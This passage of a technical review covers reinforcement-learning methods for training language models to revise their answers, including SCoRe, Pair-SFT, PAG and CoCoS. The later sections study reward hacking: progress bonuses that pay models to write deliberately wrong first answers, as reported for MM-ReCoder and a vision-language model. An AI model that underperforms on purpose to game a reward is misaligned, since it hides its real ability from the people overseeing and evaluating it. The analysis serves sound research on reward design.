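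A coding experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro had a similar result. Pair-SFT raised the share of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, that Gemini could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Before Pair-SFT, revision had raised accuracy from 53.7% to 56.7%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these changes are a net loss of three correct programs and a net gain of five.

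### Why rewarding the second answer has the same effect

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model revises answers it has just written. Kumar and colleagues tried this with a final-answer reward that trained only the second answer. Both answers improved together and the gap between them didn't grow, although the researchers had expected the second to improve more. The model soon gave the same answer twice in most cases.

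The first answer can improve without any reward of its own because the same parameters produce both it and the revision. An update that makes a correct solution more likely after the review prompt will usually make it more likely before the prompt too.

Kumar and colleagues explain the collapse by noting that two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems. Suppose one model gets 90% of them right at first and never changes an answer. Another gets 80% right at first, then fixes half of its wrong answers and breaks none. Both finish at 90%, so a reward based only on final answers can't distinguish them during training. But suppose each gets only 60% of new problems right at first, because it had partly memorized the training set. The model that never revises would stay at 60%, while the other would reach 80% if it still fixed half of its wrong answers and broke none.

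A tie doesn't explain why training should favor repetition, however. The arithmetic of fixes and breaks suggests a reason. Suppose a model changes a share u of its answers, right and wrong alike, and a changed wrong answer comes out correct with probability q. Changing a correct answer breaks it. With first-answer accuracy a, the break rate is u and the fix rate is uq, so

second-answer accuracy = a + u[(1 − a)q − a].

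If a is above 50%, the bracket is negative even when every changed wrong answer becomes correct. The model can then earn more reward by changing fewer answers, without learning which ones are wrong. Repeating every first answer would have raised untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash's second-answer accuracy from 41.4% to 52.6%. Learning to revise selectively could earn more reward, but the model would first have to learn to recognize its mistakes.

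Once repetition sets in, training has little evidence with which to reverse it. If a model changes its answer in one response out of 50, about 85% of groups of eight responses contain no changed answer at all. When every second answer repeats the first, a correct repetition has an advantage of 1 − a and a wrong one −a. Weighted by how often each occurs, they cancel:

a(1 − a) − (1 − a)a = 0.

So training neither encourages nor discourages repetition itself. A model that could already recognize some of its wrong answers might still learn to repeat those less often, but it would learn what to do instead only if it happened to produce a correction.

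Kumar and colleagues tried crediting the first answer with part of the second answer's reward, using a turn discount of 0.8 and a small progress bonus, but the model still collapsed. They eventually fixed this by training in two stages, the first of which rewards better second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's.

### The same decline in open models

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, repeated the experiment with open models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 7,500 MATH problems, always having it write two answers, and recorded how often the second result differed from the first. That share fell rapidly during training. It also fell rapidly in a version where the model judged its first answer but had to rewrite it whatever the verdict. (Their own method lets the model keep an answer that it judges correct.)

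The accuracies in the table complicate this explanation. They are averages over 32 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. SCoRe, the two-stage remedy, was run using Jiang and colleagues' own implementation.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, first answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B, second answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B, gain in points | Llama3-8B, first answer | Llama3-8B, second answer | Llama3-8B, gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
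| None | 53.2% | 52.4% | −0.8 | 28.7% | 26.6% | −2.1 |
| One answer | 61.6% | 62.4% | +0.8 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 0.0 |
| Two answers | 62.1% | 64.0% | +1.9 | 33.3% | 35.4% | +2.1 |
| SCoRe | 61.9% | 63.9% | +2.0 | 32.0% | 35.2% | +3.2 |

The supposedly collapsed Qwen model still gained 1.9 points by revising, about as much as with SCoRe, which required fixing at least 5% of its wrong answers. Its answers had become much less likely to change, but it hadn't fallen to zero fixes and zero breaks like the extended Pair-SFT model. Jiang and colleagues also tested the checkpoint with the best validation score, which may have come before the decline was complete. A falling rate of changed answers is therefore a warning sign of collapse, but it doesn't show that revision has become useless.

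The harm done by revising also cannot fully explain why the Qwen model revised less after training. Before training, the model lost only 0.8 points by revising, so repeating every answer would have earned it very little extra reward.

### Repetition without any revision training

One possible reason is that reinforcement learning makes a model more repetitive, even when it never sees a second answer in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a model to answer once, then gave it up to five attempts at each problem, with a message such as "try again" after each wrong answer. On about 70% of the problems it failed five times, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Repeating an answer could not have protected a correct one, because the message appeared only after a wrong answer.

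They also compared publicly available models before and after training with several reinforcement-learning methods. The share of answers that differed from all earlier attempts fell in every comparison. It fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model, from 57.6% to 51.7% for a 7-billion one, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion one.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to training that concentrates probability on a few responses. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), the chance that two independent attempts agree is

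Σ q(y)² ≥ exp(−H),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Take a model that gives one answer 60% of the time and two others 20% each. Two attempts agree 44% of the time. If training raises the favorite to 90% and leaves 5% for each of the others, they agree about 82% of the time.

The formula assumes that the model ignores its earlier attempts. A model that used the "try again" message could rule out the answer it had just given. When Liu and colleagues trained with the message in the prompt and a penalty for repeated answers, the share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90%. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause repetition. Still, some of the decline in changed answers that Kumar's and Jiang's teams saw may come from this general narrowing rather than from anything specific to revision.

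Revision can still lower accuracy after a model is trained on single answers. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model this way, its first answers reached 61.8% accuracy, higher than with SCoRe, but revision lowered that to 59.4%. Rewarding the final answer doesn't always suppress changes either. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with this reward fixed wrong answers and broke correct ones slightly more often than before. Its gain from revision was 0.17 points, compared with 0.11 before training.

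### When is it right not to revise?

Keeping an answer is better whenever a revised one is less likely to be correct. For many models, this makes never revising better than always revising. Zhang compared the two policies in 82 combinations of model and dataset, and always revising lowered accuracy in 39.

A model that never revises can miss large gains in accuracy. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers and 72.3% when it revised them all. Zhang then trained a small classifier to choose which answers to revise, based on features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. Accuracy rose to 86.0%, though Zhang regards the classifier results as exploratory. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, the classifier revised too little. Accuracy stayed at 56.1%, the same as without revision, while revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%.

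A model may also revise less because its first answers have improved. A perfect reviser would change every wrong answer and no correct ones, so if its first-answer accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, the share of answers it changed would fall from 50% to 10% with no loss of skill. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a similar decline in a model trained to write programs for graphics processors, with feedback from running them. The average number of attempts fell as the reward rose, because more of the early attempts worked. On harder tasks, later attempts still raised the success rate considerably. But that success rate counts only the best attempt, so it doesn't show whether the model also broke working programs.

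The fix rate helps separate these cases. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had recent models revise their answers without any special training. One of their tasks was SAT, in which the model must make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. A solution can be hard to find but is easy to check. Another was BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The table uses only the BBEH questions without answer options. Its rates are calculated from the published shares, and it includes the extended Pair-SFT model for comparison.

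| Model and task | First-answer accuracy | Fixes plus breaks, share of all problems | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 3.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 17.9% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 80.9% | 2.2% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Pair-SFT, plus correct-to-correct, MATH | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro changed the correctness of few answers on either task. It fixed every wrong answer on SAT but left more than 90% of its wrong answers on BBEH uncorrected. The Pair-SFT model had far more room to improve than Gemini had on either task, but it did not improve.

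A low fix rate like Gemini's on BBEH could mean that the model doesn't revise or that it can't solve the remaining problems. If training leaves mainly the deeper errors, the fix rate can fall even if the model revises as often as before. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found a pattern consistent with this over repeated rounds. DeepSeek, whose errors were mostly not calculation slips, corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and then stopped improving, while GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% by the third.

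A model's failure to correct wrong answers is therefore weak evidence of collapse. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gave models trained by reinforcement learning 200 wrong solutions, 100 each from GSM8K and MATH, and asked for corrections in Korean. The training hadn't taught them to correct themselves, but the paper attributes this to their weak reasoning in Korean, not to a learned tendency not to revise.

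Counting changed answers separately for right and wrong first answers helps distinguish a model that tries to revise and fails from one that has collapsed. The first will often replace one wrong answer with another, while the collapsed model will repeat its answer. Accuracy and fix rate can't separate them, because both models score zero. Testing the model on the same set of old wrong answers throughout training also helps, because the problems then don't get harder as the model improves. Pair-SFT without the correct-to-correct examples improved on such a set while getting worse on its own answers, so an unwillingness to revise can't have been its only problem.

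## How does rewarding progress between attempts work?

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) trains a model to revise in two stages. In the first, the model learns to write better second answers while a penalty keeps its first answers close to the original model's. In the second, training rewards both answers and adds a progress bonus to the second answer's reward, which is positive if the revision fixes a wrong answer and negative if it breaks a correct one. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, and other groups have since rebuilt it on open models.

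### Stage I: holding the first answer still

Stage I guards against never-revise collapse by making it expensive for the model to improve its first answer and copy it. It maximizes the average of

r2 − β2 × KL(first answer),

where the KL term covers only the first answer and the original model is the reference. A weaker KL penalty, with weight β1 = 0.01, applies to both answers throughout training. Kumar and colleagues set β2 to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, so the penalty on the first answer is 10 or 25 times as strong as the general one.

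Stage I does not reward the first answer itself. This gives up some accuracy, since a better first answer usually leads to a better second one, but Stage I only has to produce a good starting point for Stage II. The aim is a model that tries different second answers and gets some right, so Stage II has corrections to strengthen.

The penalty doesn't rule out copying. A model could repeat its first answers word for word, without improving them, and still score higher than the untrained model does by revising. To do much better, the model would have to fix wrong answers, because its first answers can't improve much. In the training runs, the model kept changing its answers in Stage II if it had been through Stage I, but soon stopped if it hadn't.

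### Stage II: paying for the change

Stage II starts from the Stage I model. The first answer now earns r1, and the second earns

r2 + α(r2 − r1),

with the weak KL penalty on each. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1 and use 10, which gives these rewards for the second answer:

| First answer | Second answer | r2 | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
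| Correct | Wrong (a break) | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Wrong | Correct (a fix) | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fix seems to pay 11 times as much as keeping a correct answer. But when the model writes its second answer, it can no longer change the first. If the first answer is correct, the second can earn 1 or −10. If the first is wrong, the second can earn 11 or 0. The gap is 11 in both cases, so the model has as much to gain by keeping a correct answer as by fixing a wrong one. Rearranging the reward shows why:

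r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 + α)r2 − αr1.

The second answer affects only the first term.

The method also sets the turn discount γ to zero, so the second answer's reward goes only to the second answer's tokens. Otherwise, the term −αr1 would count against a correct first answer. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that when a single response contained both answers, a model trained with a shaped reward learned to give wrong first answers after about 200 training steps.

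In some runs, Kumar and colleagues also had the model revise first answers sampled from the original model. This gave it a wider range of first answers to practice revising in Stage II, when its own may have moved away from the original model's. They found this especially useful when training data were limited.

### What the baseline knows

Training uses advantages, so the effect of the bonus depends on the baseline. Suppose there are two baselines for each question, one for responses with a correct first answer and one for responses with a wrong one. The term αr1 is then the same for every response that shares a baseline, so it cancels:

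advantage = (1 + α) × (r2 − probability of a correct second answer, given r1).

This is the advantage under a final-answer reward, multiplied by 1 + α. With α = 10, the bonus only makes the training signal for the second answer 11 times as strong relative to the first answer's reward and the KL penalty. Multiplying r2 by 11 would do the same thing.

In practice, the baseline may not depend on whether the first answer was right. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) rebuilt SCoRe by sampling eight responses to each question and comparing each one with the average of the other seven, regardless of their first answers. Kumar's team used a similar family of methods.

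In an invented example, a model gets a question right on its first attempt half the time. When it revises, it fixes 20% of its wrong answers and breaks 10% of its correct ones. The table shows the advantage of each outcome with and without the bonus, first with separate baselines and then with one baseline for all responses.

| Outcome | No bonus, separate baselines | No bonus, shared baseline | Bonus, separate baselines | Bonus, shared baseline |
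|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer kept | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.10 | −0.05 |
| Break | −0.90 | −0.55 | −9.90 | −11.05 |
| Fix | 0.80 | 0.45 | 8.80 | 9.95 |
| Wrong answer kept | −0.20 | −0.55 | −2.20 | −1.05 |

With separate baselines, the bonus multiplies every advantage by 11. With a shared baseline and no bonus, fixing a wrong answer has the same advantage as keeping a correct one, and breaking a correct answer has the same advantage as leaving a wrong one unfixed. Adding the bonus gives fixes a higher advantage than kept correct answers, and breaks a lower advantage than unfixed mistakes. It also gives keeping a correct answer a slightly negative advantage, even though the model could not have done better.

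These distortions average out. For a given first answer, a shared baseline shifts the advantage of every possible second answer by the same amount, and an equal push on all of them has no average effect, because their probabilities must still sum to one. But the model usually writes only one second answer to each first answer, so the shift adds noise to individual updates. For a question with first-answer accuracy a, its size is

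[1 − (1 + α)(ρ + δ)] × (r1 − a).

In the example, the shift is 0.35 in either direction without the bonus and 1.15 with it. The bonus also makes the signal 11 times as strong, so the noise relative to the signal falls from 0.35 to about 0.10. Multiplying r2 by 11 would leave that ratio at 0.35. Subtracting αr1 therefore partly makes up for a baseline that doesn't depend on the first answer's mark. The subtraction helps most when a model rarely changes its answers, such as one close to never-revise collapse. If ρ + δ exceeds about 55% for a question, the bonus increases the relative noise. Kumar and colleagues compared the bonus only with no bonus, so their results don't separate this noise reduction from the effect of giving the second answer more weight.

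Another approach gives the baseline the missing information. *Learning to Correct* (2026) studies models that get a second attempt only after the first has failed. One of its methods compares second attempts only with each other, so their baseline comes entirely from responses whose first answer was wrong. This separated the two training signals but weighted training too heavily toward first attempts. A recalibrated version, CAL-GRPO, produced the strongest correction on second attempts.

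The weighting effect disappears if a group-relative method divides the second answer's rewards by their own spread, because the factor of 11 cancels.

### Results on mathematics and code

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, including 4,500 problems from the original test set, and tested it on the other 500. For code, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and tested it on HumanEval. The table converts their published shares into counts and adds the fix rate, break rate and break-even accuracy.

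| Test and model | First answer | Second answer | Fixes | Breaks | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 23 | 79 | 9.7% | 30.0% | 24.4% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 29 | 7 | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86.1% |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | 13 | 8 | 17.1% | 9.1% | 65.3% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 25 | 5 | 32.1% | 5.8% | 84.6% |

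On MATH, the untrained model's first-answer accuracy was more than twice its break-even accuracy, so revision lowered its accuracy a lot. Training raised the break-even accuracy to 86%, well above the model's new first-answer accuracy of 60%. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer breaks. The trained model broke 72 fewer correct answers and fixed only six more wrong ones. At 60% first-answer accuracy, revision would still have gained about 2.5 points with the new break rate and the old fix rate, but it would have lost about 12 with the new fix rate and the old break rate.

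Revising lowered the model's accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, which gives the paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points in self-correction. Most of that improvement is avoided harm, which the model could also have achieved by never revising. A harder test is to compare SCoRe with the model that the same team trained to answer only once, which scored 61.8% with its first answers. SCoRe's second answers scored 64.4%, or 13 more problems out of 500, but it had to answer each problem twice.

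The extra computation used for revision could instead go toward sampling more independent answers and taking a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues compared the two approaches with 32 responses per problem. Voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and revising each once before the vote raised it by 10.5. Revision therefore improved accuracy more than extra sampling did, at least for this model and number of responses.

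After training, the model fixed 12 more wrong answers on HumanEval and broke three fewer correct ones. Its first answers were no better than before, so the higher final accuracy came entirely from revision. The training problems came from a different dataset, MBPP, which suggests that the model learned something more general than how to revise MBPP programs. However, HumanEval is small, so each problem changes accuracy by 0.6 points.

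Training a model to fix its own mistakes seems to matter. A model trained with SCoRe repaired 60.6% of the faulty programs written by PaLM 2, hardly more than one trained with Pair-SFT. But unlike Pair-SFT, SCoRe also made the model much better at revising its own programs.

### How much each part contributes

Kumar and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and repeated the MATH experiment.

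| Version | First answer | Second answer | Revision gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4.4 points |
| Without the progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | 2.6 points |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | 2.2 points |
| Supervised training (STaR) in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | 2.2 points |

Removing the bonus reduced the revision gain by 1.8 points, or nine problems, and left first-answer accuracy unchanged. Removing Stage I reduced the gain slightly more and also lowered first-answer accuracy a little. Revision still improved accuracy after either change. Replacing reinforcement learning with supervised training in Stage II lowered final accuracy the most, by six points.

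With 29 fixes and 7 breaks, the full method's gain has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of test problems alone. The gain is therefore fairly secure, but the differences between versions could be partly chance, especially since a second training run might give different results. The ablations also give only net gains, so we can't tell whether the bonus produced more fixes or prevented more breaks.

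In a ten-answer test, the trained model's accuracy rose only slightly after the second answer and then leveled off. If its fix and break rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have risen from 64.4% on the second answer to about 68% on the third and 81% on the tenth. Kumar and colleagues suggest that repeated revision soon produces responses unlike those the model saw in training, which covered only two answers. The first revision may also fix most of the mistakes the model can fix. SCoRe still did better than the alternatives. The untrained model never beat its own first-answer accuracy, and Pair-SFT didn't improve after its second answer.

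### Tests on open models

Jiang and colleagues compared their own version of SCoRe with plain two-answer training, which has neither Stage I nor the bonus. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the results were almost the same, with each method gaining about two points from revision. They also trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Test | Plain training, first answer | Plain training, second answer | SCoRe, first answer | SCoRe, second answer |
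|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 80.0% | 81.2% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Minerva Math | 35.3% | 35.4% | 36.7% | 37.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 17.3% | 13.1% | 16.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.9% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Average | 35.8% | 36.9% | 34.8% | 37.4% |

SCoRe's average revision gain was 2.6 points, against 1.1 for plain training. But its first answers were a point less accurate, so its final accuracy was only half a point higher. On Llama3-8B, SCoRe also had the larger gain, but the final accuracies were nearly equal. A larger revision gain doesn't by itself show that a method is better, because weaker first answers leave more to fix.

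Jiang and colleagues did not replicate the method exactly. They used α = 1, having found no improvement with 5 or 10, and they report using no KL penalty in training. If that included Stage I, their version lacked the penalty meant to keep the first answer from changing. They also used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second network to estimate the baseline from the text so far. That network receives the first answer as input and may partly learn to recognize whether it is right. A larger α would then mostly give the second answer more weight, which may be why it didn't help.

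The same team tested the bonus within their own method, PAG, in which the model judges its first answer and revises it only if it judges it wrong. They combined the bonus with separate normalization, which rescales the advantages for answering and for judging independently. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH:

| Separate normalization | Progress bonus | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
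| No | No | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| No | Yes | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Yes | No | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 62.2% | 65.2% |

The bonus helped only when combined with separate normalization. Jiang and colleagues suggest that when the two roles are normalized together, the advantages from judging dilute the effect of the bonus. But the largest difference in final accuracy is only 0.8 points, and much of that could be variation between training runs.

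Stage I can fail outright on small models. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B with programming exercises. The KL penalty on the first answer grew very large, and the reward fell to zero. They think this is because small models write nearly the same answer twice, so a penalty that holds the first answer in place also restrains the second. Among cases where the second answer was wrong, Qwen had barely edited the first in 93%, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Llama had made no edits in 99%.

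To test the idea, Cho and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen to write two different answers. Training then stayed stable, even with β2 at 0.25. Without the first-answer penalty, training was also stable for the ordinary Qwen model, but Llama still collapsed, perhaps because it solved too few problems to learn from an all-or-nothing reward. The proposed explanation fits the fine-tuning result and shows why the reward might fail to rise. It is less clear why the penalty should grow, since a model that barely changes would incur almost none.

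Their own method drops Stage I and scores each program by the share of tests it passes, so a revision can earn credit for passing one more test. With this partial credit, Qwen's accuracy on MBPP rose from 45.0% on the first answer to 54.2% on the second, while with all-or-nothing scores it rose from 45.0% to 51.2%. On HumanEval, revision raised accuracy by 3.0 points with either kind of score.

Abbasloo and Cheng followed the original recipe more closely, with α = 10, a KL weight of 0.1 on the first answer in Stage I, and no discounting of rewards across turns. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B three times each and tested them on nine benchmarks. In these tests, the model writes an argument against its first answer and then answers again, so the results aren't directly comparable with revision gains from a prompt to review the answer.

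| Model and training | First answer | Answer after its own counterargument | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3% | 50.0% | −3.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B, single answers | 54.1% | 50.1% | −4.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% | −2.1 points |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 27.0% | 19.9% | −7.1 points |
| Gemma-2 9B, single answers | 37.0% | 23.1% | −13.9 points |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 32.9% | 31.5% | −1.4 points |

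SCoRe reduced the loss on both models but didn't turn it into a gain. On Gemma, it also produced weaker first answers than single-answer training did, probably because Stage I took up half of the 100 training steps and kept the first answers close to the untrained model's. The Gemma results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of almost 11 points on one set of school mathematics questions.

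## Can the reward pay a model to get its first answer wrong?

The reward can encourage a wrong first answer if training credits that answer with a bonus the second answer receives for improving on it. A mistake that the model later fixes may then receive more reward than an answer that was right from the start. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each answer only with its own reward, but some models trained with other methods have learned to write worse first answers. A milder problem arises even without a bonus, because a model that often fixes its mistakes loses less reward by making them.

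### How credit reaches the first answer

In SCoRe's second stage, the first answer earns r1 and the second earns r2 + α(r2 − r1). Suppose training also credits the first answer with a fraction γ of the second answer's reward. The first answer's return, meaning all the reward credited to it, is then

r1 + γ[r2 + α(r2 − r1)] = (1 − γα)r1 + γ(1 + α)r2.

The weight on r1 is negative when γα is greater than 1. The table gives the first answer's return in SCoRe's own setting (γ = 0), in one that Kumar and colleagues tried separately (γ = 0.8), and with SCoRe's bonus and full credit (γ = 1).

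| First answer | Second answer | α = 10, γ = 0 | α = 1, γ = 0.8 | α = 10, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1 | 0.2 | −9 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 | 1.6 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With full credit, a wrong answer that the model later fixes earns 11, while two correct answers earn 2. The model won't fix every mistake, so the averages matter too. With a fix rate of ρ and a break rate of δ, a correct first answer earns more on average than a wrong one by

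1 + γ − γ(1 + α)(ρ + δ).

With α = 10 and γ = 1, the average advantage of a correct first answer over a wrong one is 2 − 11(ρ + δ), which turns negative once ρ + δ passes about 18%. For a model that fixes 20% of its wrong answers and breaks 10% of its correct ones, a correct first answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 2.2. Breaks reduce the advantage because only a correct first answer can lead to the −9. For the models that Kumar and colleagues trained, ρ + δ was about 17% on MATH and 38% on HumanEval. With γ = 1, a correct first answer would have had almost no advantage on MATH, and a wrong one would have earned more on HumanEval.

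Those rates describe ordinary mistakes. If a model can already solve a problem, a mistake it makes on purpose should be much easier to fix, so ρ could approach 100%. A safer condition is γα < 1, which guarantees that two correct answers earn more than a fix. With α = 10, this requires a turn discount γ below 0.1.

The setting with α = 1 and γ = 0.8 meets this condition, and the model still collapsed into not revising. This is consistent with the returns, since two correct answers give the highest return and a model can get them by improving its first answer and copying it. But the run is weak evidence about the turn discount itself, because its bonus was a tenth of SCoRe's and it was a variant of standard two-answer training, apparently without Stage I.

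### A payment missing from the bonus

The shaping theorem explains how the bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose a designer assigns a potential of αr1 to the text after the first answer and a potential of zero at the start and the end. The first answer then earns an extra αr1 and the second loses αr1, so the two changes cancel. The progress bonus subtracts αr1 from the second answer's reward without adding it to the first's, and it also adds αr2 at the end.

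The bicycle program that Klassen describes exploited the same kind of gap in its reward. It was rewarded for riding toward the goal but not penalized for riding away. In two-answer training with full credit, a wrong first answer is like riding away, and fixing it is like riding back.

Adding the missing αr1 to the first answer would change its return, with α = 10 and γ = 1, from −9r1 + 11r2 to r1 + 11r2. Two correct answers would then earn 12 and a fix 11, so getting the first answer wrong would no longer raise the return. The theorem's guarantee still wouldn't apply, because the αr2 at the end makes the second answer count for more. Suppose one model scores 75% on first answers and 79% on second answers, and another scores 70% and 80%. The original reward, r1 + r2, ranks the first model higher, by 1.54 to 1.50, while the new one ranks the second higher, by 9.50 to 9.44.

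A designer can also avoid the problem by rewarding a correct first answer generously. In Abbasloo and Cheng's method, the model answers, argues against its answer and then gives a final answer. A correct first answer earns 1 point, and a correct final answer normally earns 1 more. The final answer earns 2 if the first answer and the one proposed in the counterargument were both wrong, because the model then has to find the right answer itself. Correcting a wrong first answer therefore never earns more than the 2 points for being right throughout. In either case, the model can earn another 0.4 for judging the counterargument correctly. Abbasloo and Cheng report that the training didn't reduce first-answer accuracy.

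### Models that learned to start badly

In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a bad first attempt can increase a model's reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Python code that reproduces a chart from an image. After writing its first program, the model receives the resulting chart or an error message, then writes a second program. A scoring program compares the generated chart with the original on type, layout, text and colors. The model therefore revises with outside feedback, and its answers receive graded scores rather than marks of right or wrong.

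In the basic version, the reward depended only on the second program. Tang and colleagues then added a bonus of 0.1 (a perfect program receives 1) whenever the second program scored higher than the first. Every token in both programs received the full reward (γ = 1).

| Reward | First programs that ran | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
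| Second score, plus bonus | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Second score, plus bonus and half the first score | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |

With the bonus, more than a third of the first programs failed to run, and the model improved 87.5% of its charts. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model was writing very poor first programs on purpose. Its final score was only 0.4 points higher than without the bonus, so nearly all of its apparent skill at revision came from starting with worse programs.

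Adding half the first score to the reward stopped this, but the model then repeated its code more than half the time. A small deliberate flaw in the first answer would still have increased the total reward. Lowering the first score by one point out of 100 would have reduced the reward by about 0.005 and could have earned the 0.1 bonus. The model didn't learn that strategy during the training run, so models don't always learn the exploits that a reward permits.

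### Choosing a weight for the first answer

Cho and colleagues met the same problem in CoCoS, their method for teaching small models to correct code. It gives the tokens of both answers the reward

(r2 − r1) + w·r1 = r2 − (1 − w)r1,

where r1 and r2 are the shares of tests that the two programs pass. The paper calls w a discount factor, but it sets how much the first answer's score counts, so it is different from the turn discount. If each program is simply right or wrong, a correct first answer earns on average w − ρ − δ more than a wrong one.

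| w | Reward | Average value of a correct first answer | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r2 − r1 | −(ρ + δ) | First-answer scores fell |
| 0.5 | r2 − 0.5r1 | 0.5 − ρ − δ | The chosen setting |
| 1 | r2 | 1 − ρ − δ | The model didn't learn to correct itself |
| 2 | r2 + r1 | 2 − ρ − δ | Training was unstable |

At w = 0, a correct first answer lowers the average reward no matter how well the model revises. At w = 1, CoCoS becomes a final-answer reward, and Cho and colleagues saw the two answers become closely tied, as they do when a model collapses into never revising. They attribute the instability at w = 2 to the difficulty of telling which answer earned the reward.

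The chosen value, 0.5, is a compromise, since a fix still earns 1 and a kept correct answer only 0.5. It worked because these models fix few of their mistakes. After training, ρ + δ on MBPP was about 24% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11% for Llama-3.2-1B and 27% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. All three are below 50%, so a correct first answer still earned more on average. If a model revised well enough to push the sum above 50%, the same setting would favor wrong first answers.

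The models trained on MBPP. HumanEval and ODEX, a set of 439 Python problems, test whether the skill carries over.

| Model | MBPP, first | MBPP, second | HumanEval, first | HumanEval, second | ODEX, first | ODEX, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.0% | 54.2% | 29.3% | 32.3% | 23.0% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.2% | 59.4% | 34.1% | 39.6% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 48.2% | 60.4% | 22.6% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 31.4% |

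Revision raised accuracy in all nine cases. The largest gain was 12.2 points, for Llama according to the paper's text but for DeepSeek-Coder according to its tables. On MBPP, five rewordings of the review prompt lowered second-answer accuracy by only 0.8 points on average, so the models hadn't just learned to respond to one wording.

The improvement over the starting models is less informative. Cho and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on another dataset so that the test software could read its code. After this fine-tuning, Qwen scored only 9.0% on MBPP with no examples in the prompt. The original Qwen model had scored 43.8% with three examples, close to the 45.0% that the CoCoS model reached on its first answers.

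For comparison, Cho and colleagues trained models only to revise first answers written in advance. On ODEX, this version of Qwen gained 13.6 points from revision, more than twice the 5.9 points with CoCoS. But its first-answer accuracy fell from 21.2% before training to 10.9%, and its final accuracy was 24.6%, against 28.9% with CoCoS. The reward couldn't have encouraged wrong first answers, because the model didn't write the first answers during training. The decline must have come from changes to the parameters that the model uses for both answers.

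### When a fixable mistake costs less

A final-answer reward never gives more for a fixed answer than for one that was right throughout, but a mistake loses less reward on average if the model is likely to fix it. If the model fixes wrong answers at a constant rate ρ and breaks correct ones at a constant rate δ, second-answer accuracy is ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a, where a is first-answer accuracy. Each extra point of first-answer accuracy therefore adds only 1 − ρ − δ points to second-answer accuracy. Lin and colleagues argue that the better a model becomes at fixing its mistakes, the less this reward encourages it to avoid them.

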